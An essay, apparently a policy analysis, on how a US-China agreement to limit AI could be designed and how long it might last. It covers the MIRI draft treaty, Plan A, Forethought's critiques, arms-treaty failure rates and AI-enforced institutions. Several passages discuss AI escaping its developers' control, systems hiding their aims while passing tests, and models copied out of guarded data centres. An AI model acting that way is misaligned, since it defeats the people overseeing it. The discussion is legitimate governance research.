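At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders again took different positions. Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump also said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, though he gave no details. Xi's position is hard to interpret because slower American developers would give China time to catch up, but a freeze on both sides would preserve the American lead.

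The most specific promise came the next day, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

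Amir argues that human control of lethal force and crisis channels are good places to start, because each country benefits from them whatever its rival does. A military that lets its systems escalate without permission endangers itself first. If Amir is right, these are the promises the United States and China are most likely to keep, but keeping them would be little evidence that either country would honour a limit on training.

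## AI agreements designed to last only as long as needed

Trump and Xi have agreed to keep talking about AI, but neither government has published a plan for limiting it together. Researchers outside government have written several. Some of these researchers assume that any agreement will eventually fail, so they try to design one that will achieve its purpose before then. They disagree about what that purpose is and how long it will take to achieve.

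### Buying time for smarter researchers

On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban on frontier AI could not last forever, because researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI, perhaps by studying existing models, and some rogue actor might eventually get around the ban. They expect researchers to learn enough to build AI more efficiently before they learn enough to align it. They guess that a permanent ban would require draconian control over what people think and do. Even if it did not, they would consider it a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to change and to explore the stars.

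Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer the agreement to end once biotechnology has made people much more intelligent. Alignment researchers now learn by trial and error, but a failure to align a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that smarter researchers could get alignment right the first time.

In the discussion after the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one of the plan's authors estimated that a large rise in intelligence across most of the population would take at least 40 years, partly because the first enhanced children would have to grow up before the practice became normal. A small group of exceptional researchers might appear sooner, but the same author doubted that they would be more cautious, since many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent.

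### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft agreement bans training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those that take between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released almost two years ago, in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover new models trained on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

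The draft agreement would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. It would also ban research that would make general AI systems more capable or undermine the monitoring. Scher and colleagues think this ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Members could punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or air strikes, even against countries that never joined.

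The restrictions could end once alignment researchers had a several-year record of solving the problems they took on, and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to continue development. Amendments need the consensus of an executive council that begins with two members, the United States and China. This prevents a government that no longer wants the limits from amending them alone, but it could also let either country keep them in place after researchers had solved alignment.

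An earlier text on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposes a treaty of unlimited duration that a country could leave with twelve months' notice under the usual supreme interests clause. During that year, the country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still face air strikes afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

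A small country might accept those terms. But if the United States or China left, it would probably be to use its chips, so it would have little reason to follow the procedure. Helfer's warning about treaties without exit clauses applies here too, because governments that want to leave may cheat if leaving lawfully gains them almost nothing.

Scher and colleagues doubt parts of their own plan. They want a halt that could last decades but concede that this may not be practical. Leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. The draft also lets existing chips keep running, so a violator would be close to breakout. If members scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more.

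### How cheaper training wears down a limit

Scher and colleagues write that past trends suggest the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold every year. A fixed limit therefore weakens even if everyone obeys it. Suppose training a dangerous system took 10^26 operations when the agreement began. At that rate, it would take 10^24 after about four years, which is the most the draft allows, and 10^22 after about eight, which needs no approval. Nobody knows the true starting figure, but if it were ten times larger or smaller, these dates would move by only about two years.

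The research ban is meant to slow algorithmic progress. One commenter on Plan A, which also tries to do this, doubted that regulators could do more than halve the pace. They can count chips and factories, but they would have to judge a stream of small algorithmic improvements that each looked harmless. Halving the pace would double the periods in the example to about eight and seventeen years. A breakthrough could shorten them again. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

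Members could keep lowering the limits, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Such an agreement's failure rate would rise with age, whereas a self-entrenching regime's would fall. If the rate began at 2 percent a year and rose by one percentage point each year, the agreement would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting five years, 51 percent of lasting ten, and less than 1 percent of lasting thirty.

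### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a faster plan in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. They locate nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Companies must publish their research but can keep building better systems, up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. Around 2035, development stops at systems about as capable as the best human experts. For the next five years these systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

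Under Plan A, countries would give up far less than under the MIRI draft. Plan A projects that the economy will be growing by about 85 percent a year by 2033, even with the slowdown. That should make compliance easier, though the chips and factories behind that growth would also be more valuable to a government that decided to cheat.

The off-ramp depends on AI systems that researchers do not yet fully trust. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that human researchers alone probably could not solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion human-level systems thinking a hundred times faster might do it in a few years if they were aligned and honest. Scher and colleagues call a similar idea an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. Kokotajlo and his coauthors give their plan, or something like it,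 a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and he puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the plan allows the pause to continue.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the hurry in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The deal may break down, as New START and the Iran deal did. A government may also have hidden some of its chips. Plan A estimates that about 1.5 percent of existing chips would be missed, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Within a few decades, training may also take so little computing power that a university's computers would be enough. Alexander adds that the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that AI might help prevent also accumulate during a delay, a reason the plan's main text leaves out.

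The danger from hidden chips depends on whether their number or their share of the total matters more. Plan A lets legal projects grow so large that a secret one should fall behind. If the legal stock grew a hundredfold, hidden chips would fall from 1.5 percent of the total to about 0.015 percent. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are right about an AI system that escapes its developers' control, which could do great harm no matter how many chips other countries had, unless those countries' own AI systems could contain it. The share matters more if the fear is that one government will use a secret system to dominate another.

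### Deciding when restraint should end

A temporary agreement needs a way to determine when it has achieved its purpose. Finke examined arms and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that defined the conditions for this. They mainly set out how a country could leave early.

Finke compares several "relaxation conditions", or conditions for loosening the limits. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. Waiting for a period without serious AI accidents would give anyone who wanted to keep the limits a reason to cause an accident.

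Testing the models themselves is a more direct way to judge their safety, but a model can pass a test and still be unsafe. In one case Finke cites, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Because no condition is good enough yet, Finke would put the limits in force for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions. If members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, compared with the twelve months required by the text on Yudkowsky and Soares's website. The shorter notice would let members react if an outsider started to catch up. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the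 exit clause.

Finke's proposal has the same weakness as New START, which ended because the parties failed to agree on something new. The limits could instead stay in force until members agreed to relax them, but then one country could keep them in place indefinitely by refusing. That would be harmful if AI had become safe. Ending the limits while AI was still dangerous could be worse, because the result might be irreversible.

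### What the historical failure rates imply

The table uses three of the yearly failure rates estimated from arms agreements. Its last three columns assume that the off-ramp has the same chance of arriving every year, with an average wait of five, ten or thirty years.

| Yearly failure rate | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years | Off-ramp first, 5-year wait | 10-year wait | 30-year wait |
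|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (all sixteen agreements) | 94% | 89% | 70% | 94% | 89% | 74% |
| 5.2% (seven weapons caps) | 77% | 59% | 20% | 79% | 66% | 39% |
| 8.2% (caps, to first defection) | 65% | 43% | 8% | 71% | 55% | 29% |

If an AI agreement failed at the caps' rate of 5.2 percent a year, it would have about a 69 percent chance of lasting the seven years that Finke's proposal allows, a 56 percent chance of lasting the eleven years of Plan A, and a 12 percent chance of lasting through a 40-year programme to raise human intelligence. These figures are rough because the statistical range around the caps' rate is wide. At 2.1 percent a year, the low end, the chance of lasting ten years is 81 percent, and at 10.7 percent, the high end, it is 32 percent.

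The case for a short agreement is strong if the conditions for safely ending it can be met quickly. But if alignment takes thirty years, an agreement likely to last seven will help little unless its members can renew it. In that case, lowering the failure rate matters more than shortening the term.

The historical failure rate is also hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. At 5.2 percent a year, Plan A would have a 44 percent chance of failing before 2040. For that estimate to hold, either the deal would have to be more durable than the weapons caps, or its failure would need about a two-thirds chance of ending without catastrophe, even if nothing else could cause one.

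Kokotajlo suggests that a deal on AI could be sturdier because a country's AI systems might turn on it, while its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to. He compares the cooperation required to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when two hostile governments stayed in constant contact and kept spying on each other. The alliance lasted long enough to win the war and broke up soon after. But its members could see their common enemy, and governments may not agree that misaligned AI is one.

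### A late collapse could be worse than no deal

Plan A slows algorithmic progress but lets chips accumulate. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, developers could use all those chips for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design more capable successors. They could also immediately adopt every published technique that the deal had kept them from using.

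Forethought, a research organization, bases its figures on the plan's estimates. Every tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so the explosion would be about 25 times faster (5 × 5) in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040.

| Deal fails in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
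|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | None | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

At the caps' failure rate, a deal made in 2029 would have about a 19 percent chance of failing before 2033 and a 25 percent chance of failing between 2033 and 2040. So there would be about a one-in-four chance of an explosion at least 25 times faster than the one the deal postponed.

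Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if the deal lasts until 2040, 90 percent if it fails after 2033, and the same as without a deal if it fails earlier. The deal then reduces the risk only if the risk without it is above about 31 percent. It would cut an 80 percent risk to about 40 percent, but raise a 10 percent risk to about 27 percent. Forethought makes the same point without these numbers, and is sympathetic to the plan overall.

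Forethought leans towards initially reversing the plan's priorities by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. If that proved too dangerous, governments could still allow more chips later. Allowing more chips first and cutting back later would be much harder, because governments would have to destroy data centres that had become enormously valuable.

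The AI Futures Project prefers that AI advance through more hardware rather than better software, because larger models built with familiar methods can reason in text that people can read, while more efficient designs may not. Better software is also easier for a secret project to steal than large numbers of chips. Forethought accepts both points but is unsure which approach is safer.

Some readers of Plan A wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry, so that restarting the race would take ten to twenty years. A co-author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but cautioned that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of legal AI, could win if the world had scrapped its own. This objection weakens with time if, as one reader believed, most such chips wear out after about five years and the project could not replace them.

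### Whether anyone would destroy the data centres

Plan A's main answer to the overhang is to destroy it if the deal fails. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one side broke the deal, the other could cut off the messages and bomb its data centres. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

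Forethought doubts that either government would enforce Plan A by attacking the other. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks, and the same fear would discourage enforcement under Plan A. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. If it attacked, it might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

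China would also come out of the exchange weaker. Under the plan, China has 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. Each country also stores chips where the other cannot reach them, roughly in proportion to what it owned before the deal, so the United States has ten times as many in storage. After both sides had destroyed everything else, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

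A threat can deter even if it probably won't be carried out. If losing its data centres were as bad for a government as losing control of its AI was in the earlier example, a 23 percent chance that the other side would carry out the threat would be enough to deter it. But the threat has to stay that credible through several changes of leader, while the losses from carrying it out grow every year. Forethought suggests handing the decision to reliable AI systems as the overhang grows.

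### No agreed way to settle disputes

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a quarrel in 2031 over a Chinese company's method for letting AI systems learn on the job. American regulators think the method is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that treaties exist to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle disagreements.

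The critic also points out that radar can show when a country has launched missiles, but no comparable alarm exists for dangerous AI research. Experts would have to judge whether research was dangerous, and they often disagree. A government might also use the threat for other purposes. If the American economy came to depend more on AI chips than the Chinese economy did, China could gain by destroying both countries' data centres.

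One of the plan's authors replied that openness and mutual vulnerability would be much better than the present race even without formal rules, and offered to adopt a better system if someone proposed one. The deal may be much better than the race, but that does not show it would last. Without a routine way to settle small disputes, any of them could grow to threaten the whole agreement.

The MIRI draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the accuser can ask the executive council for help or an inspection. That is much faster than the years of argument over Russia's missile under the INF Treaty. But if the United States accused China, the case would go to a council that might have only those two members, and the deadlines wouldn't resolve a deadlock between them.

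### Whether China would cheat while the United States complied

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a treaty would bind only the United States, because American courts and agencies would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet treaty violations during the Cold War. They add that China is behind in AI, so it gains from anything that slows the United States.

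The record of the weapons caps partly supports them. Four of the caps had a serious defection before they formally ended, and in each case the Soviet Union or Russia committed the first. But the United States openly left the ABM and INF treaties, and it abandoned the Iran deal while inspectors said Iran was complying. An American government bound by law to obey a treaty can still withdraw from it. China was not a party to any of the weapons caps, so their record is weak evidence of how it would behave.

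Plan A replies that its deal does not rely on China's good faith. It assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can, and relies on each government to inspect the other's data centres. That answers the point about domestic law only if the inspections work. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that by the project's own assessment much of the necessary monitoring technology does not exist yet. He also argues that even perfect monitoring could not give a government a reason to stay in the deal after its leaders, its technology or its relative power had changed. Versailles supports a similar worry, since the other powers knew Germany was breaking the treaty and did not stop it.

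The United States could also lose its lead if a deal failed. Plan A would attract China partly by making research public and letting China nearly match American compute. Forethought worries that this would leave China much better placed to win a renewed race, and that a Chinese victory could end in a single global dictatorship. It still judges that the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

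Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep chips and chip-making tools away from China and develop AI as fast as it can. They cite estimates that the West's control over these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten. Taken literally, that range implies a failure rate of about 7 to 13 percent a year, higher than the 5.2 percent for the weapons caps. Their alternative would therefore also last only a limited time, and it would do nothing to stop an American company from building a misaligned system during that time.

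## AI agreements designed to enforce themselves

Under the plans for a temporary agreement, the work is meant to be finished before the agreement fails. A more ambitious idea is to make the yearly failure rate decline quickly enough that the agreement has a good chance of never failing. No weapons cap has shown such a decline. But earlier treaties were run entirely by people, and some researchers think AI could do much of the enforcing, or give a single institution a lead that nobody else could close.

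### The atomic monopoly of 1946

The idea of a single dominant institution is as old as nuclear arms control. In March 1946 a US government board, with Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist, proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly on most atomic work. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the board trusted inspections less than having the authority own the facilities and materials for making bombs. It also wanted the authority's scientists to be among the world's best. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that a body that only enforced rules would not have known enough to recognize new threats.

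Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He proposed giving the authority the sole right to study atomic explosives and to run any plant that could make dangerous amounts of bomb material (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Finding such a plant run by anyone else would therefore prove a violation. The authority would spread its plants around the world, but a country that seized the plant on its territory might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch therefore added quick punishment that no country could veto, whereas the board had relied on openness and cooperation.

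The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to the order of the steps. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement to ban the weapons and destroy the stockpiles, as Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that June.

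On 30 December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote helps explain why Soviet leaders wanted a veto, since they would probably have been outvoted on any punishment. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

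Fairer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's personal files, mostly about the negotiations in late 1946. The introduction to the Digital Archive's collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. A government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept a monopoly that would prevent it from doing so.

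### A monopoly on the most advanced AI

Researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, but Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the board's idea for AI in 2024. In another recent proposal, an international organization would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities and develop advanced AI there. It would make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did, which pooled the coal and steel industries of six countries from 1952. The community lasted the full fifty years of its treaty, but its members were friendly countries under American protection, and none expected coal to give it power over the others.

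A monopoly could become harder to challenge over time because AI can help build better AI, chips and factories. Astral Codex Ten gives an example with two economies. If they start equal and one grows by 150 percent a year while the other grows by 100 percent, the first will be about nine times larger after ten years. Suppose the faster one is the monopoly, and an outsider has a 2 percent chance of overtaking it in the first year. If that chance shrinks in proportion as the gap widens, it falls by a fifth every year. The yearly chances add up to 10 percent over all future time, so the monopoly would have about a 90 percent chance of never being overtaken.

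This works only while the monopoly keeps advancing. If it stopped to avoid building something dangerous, an outsider that doubled in size every year would close a ninefold gap in a little over three years. So an authority meant to hold AI back would have to keep improving its own systems or stop outsiders from improving theirs. Leaks would also shorten its lead. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that key ideas would escape even with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

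Governments deciding whether to join would face a harsher version of the Soviet Union's problem. The better the monopoly worked, the longer its members' starting positions would last. A country that started behind might never get another chance to catch up, while the leader would have to share an advantage it could otherwise increase. Members would also disagree about who appoints the staff, where the data centres go and whose values the systems follow. Baruch thought the world might have months to respond if a country seized an atomic plant, but a country that seized an AI data centre might be able to use it that day and copy its models to other machines.

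Some people have concluded that holdouts would have to be forced to join. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government. In 1951 he predicted that the century would end in world government or catastrophe, unless something unforeseen happened. Neither happened, and hostile powers have lived with one another's nuclear weapons for more than seventy years. This is a reason to doubt that rivalry must end with one power dominating the rest, although AI might upset the balance in a way that missiles did not.

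### AI that preserves and enforces a goal

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could keep an institution faithful to its original purpose, such as banning certain weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years. It claims only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. It assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It also assumes that developers solve a version of the alignment problem, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and let it defend itself.

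The institution would first have to preserve its goal. Governments have to interpret a written treaty when they face questions its drafters never considered. The institution could instead store an AI system, or possibly a digital copy of a human mind, that understood the purpose well enough to judge new cases. Extra copies would protect it from damage. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority would be corrupt about 0.03 percent of the time with three copies and 0.001 percent with five. Copying would not fix a mistake in the original, because every copy would contain it.

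The institution would also have to act on the goal faithfully. Human officials have ambitions of their own, while developers could in principle build AI systems that have none. But a system that works in the world has to learn, and what it learns might change its aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting systems to a version that has passed extensive tests, and using fresh copies to decide hard cases. If some idea reliably changed the systems' aims, the institution could keep them from thinking about it, even if this halted progress in philosophy.

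A system might behave well in every test and misbehave only in a situation that it could recognize but testers could not create. Finnveden and colleagues propose having other systems supervise it in such situations and using tools that show what it is thinking. They consider faithful execution the least certain part of their argument, but think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any drift it wanted to avoid.

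Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. It could keep copies of everything important in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy it. AI systems would do the essential work, so strikes and mutinies would not threaten it. They could also watch anyone who might build a dangerous weapon or a rival institution. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's output. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become much cheaper and think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

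These methods would remove several common causes of a government's fall, such as the death of its leader or a revolt by its soldiers. Removing only one cause might achieve little. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age.

Rival countries could use the same methods to bind themselves to an agreement. They could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it. At first, the arrangement would need only enough protection to last a few decades, and its members could use that time to make it last for centuries. Its failure rate would then fall over time, as expected of a regime that entrenches itself.

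### Handing over weapons and penalties

Plan A ends with a step like this. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that their AI systems are aligned, governments give the systems control of what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons. The American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day policy, but the AI would refuse a nuclear launch ordered by someone attempting a coup. With war and cheating under control, the world could wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if the systems advised it. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

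Changes of government ended or weakened several nuclear agreements. A handover would address that by taking some decisions away from future governments. This would also make a handover hard to approve, because leaders would be denying their successors the right to withdraw, which arms treaties usually include.

Forethought proposes letting reliable AI systems carry out Plan A's threat of mutual compute destruction, which would take another decision away from leaders. The systems would bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation, without human approval. If leaders hesitated for even a few days, the violator might have time to finish an intelligence explosion or copy its models elsewhere. Forethought cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against chip export controls as a milder example of the pressure leaders would face.

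Automation would make the threat more believable but false alarms much more dangerous. Suppose a system checks 100 data centres once a day and wrongly reports a violation once in every 10,000 checks. It would order three or four mistaken attacks a year. Keeping the chance of any mistaken attack over thirty years below 1 percent would require an error rate below about one in 110 million checks. Developers would struggle to prove such a low rate in advance, and a hostile country might trigger an alarm on purpose. It would be safer for the system to start by switching off the chips, because owners can restart a data centre much faster than they can rebuild it.

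### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might also restrain one another without a treaty. Under an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a government that saw a rival nearing a dominant AI system would sabotage the project. It might start with cyberattacks, then disrupt the rival's chip supply, and finally bomb its data centres and power plants. Supporters expect this deterrence to arise by itself, because AI projects are easy to damage and no great power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage. Governments could then make it more predictable by telling one another how they would escalate, deliberately leaving their AI facilities open to attack, and perhaps installing off-switches under joint control.

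Deterrence of this kind needs no ratification and has no end date, and a new president could not remove a rival's threat by withdrawing from an agreement. It would therefore avoid several of the ways nuclear agreements failed.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak, however. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to strike before its rival succeeds, using intelligence that may be wrong. As with Plan A's threat, fear of retaliation would discourage the sabotage. Governments would also have to say which projects would justify an attack. A vague limit could lead to an accidental war, while a precise one would let rivals work just below it. Even if the threats kept countries level in AI, each could still race to automate its industry and armed forces.

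Attacks could also leave governments knowing less about a rival's work, as they did in Iraq and Iran. Hiding an AI project would become easier each year as the computation needed for a given capability fell. If it kept falling threefold a year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. Unless intelligence agencies improved as quickly, this kind of deterrence would become more likely to fail.

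### Whether the enforcer has to be aligned first

Researchers want a pause because they don't yet know how to align advanced AI, but governments seem to need aligned AI before they can let it enforce the pause. If so, the agreement has to survive its first years without AI enforcement. By the time AI could enforce it, the main reason for the agreement might be gone.

Finnveden and colleagues answer that an enforcer needs only a simpler kind of alignment. It could be about as capable as a human, and far less capable than the systems it would prevent. The institution would ban unaligned systems, so the enforcer would not have to compete with them, and developers could take the time to study it with slow and expensive methods. It could also make small mistakes as long as it stopped serious violations. One supporter of a long pause similarly says that a billion digital copies of a trustworthy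 person could probably keep the peace, but that letting them design a superintelligence would be much riskier.

This is a good reason to think that an enforcer would be easier to align than a superintelligence. But to stop the United States or China from leaving, it would have to be able to defeat their armed forces. Systems that capable would probably also understand their own situation well enough to hide their aims. Plan A's main safety precautions keep AI researchers inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. These precautions would not help much with an armed enforcer, because it would have to act outside the data centres.

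Less capable systems avoid much of this problem because they do not need aims of their own. Examples include software that estimates what a data centre is doing from its power use, and a chip that stops working without regular permission. Such tools are easier to trust and could help countries detect a breach sooner, but a government determined to leave the agreement could switch them off or replace them. Only a powerful system could keep a great power in an agreement against its will.

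Even with a very good enforcer, an agreement would still have a large risk of failing. Suppose it fails at the weapons caps' rate of 5.2 percent a year for ten years, until an enforcer is ready. The rate then drops to 1 percent a year and halves every ten years. The agreement has a 59 percent chance of surviving the first ten years and, if it does, an 87 percent chance of never failing afterwards, so its overall chance of lasting is about 51 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the enforcer is misaligned, the overall figure falls to 46 percent, and there is about a 6 percent chance that governments will have armed the kind of system they were trying to prevent.

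### What a very durable ban could cost

The surveillance needed to make a ban last could also make it oppressive. Critics of an indefinite pause argue that it would probably need a global police state. They note that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, though most would gain from it, and that a country could gain far more by breaking an AI ban than by being a tax haven. Enforcement would also have to become stricter as computing became cheaper. The price of computing has halved about every two or three years since 1945, so a ban that made chips ten times more expensive might lose its effect within a decade. Preventing better algorithms could mean policing research and speech, because they often come from small experiments and published ideas.

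A ban might also continue after the reason for it has gone. If an AI system could be hiding its aims, nobody could prove it safe, and a government that demanded proof might extend the pause forever. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear plants, which turned into a complete phase-out. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had delayed it only months before the accident. But an AI pause could still gain defenders, such as workers whose jobs it protected. Every extra year would postpone the medical and economic benefits of AI.

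Supporters of a pause reply that most countries would rather end it than accept a police state, so a pause would be more likely to collapse than to lead to tyranny. That is plausible for democracies that still control their own armed forces. It is less reassuring for the roughly one-quarter of the world's people who already live in closed autocracies, or for anyone if AI systems have replaced the soldiers who might refuse to obey. Supporters also point out that a temporary pause can be useful, and that regulators could allow particular systems as researchers show them to be safe. Inspectors can watch data centres instead of everyone while training still requires large ones, but the critics' argument becomes stronger once ordinary computers are enough.

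Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those people endorse, for example through a democratic vote. The supporter of a long pause who imagined digital peacekeepers would set deadlines in advance, which might allow developers to build more capable systems after 100 years unless 80 percent of people voted against it.

Any procedure for changing the rules also gives the regime another way to fail. If the world voted every ten years, and each vote had a 5 percent chance of ending the ban too early, the ban would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Its failure rate could approach zero only if voters became steadily less likely to end it too early. Without the votes, the ban might last longer, but nobody could correct an error in its original goal.
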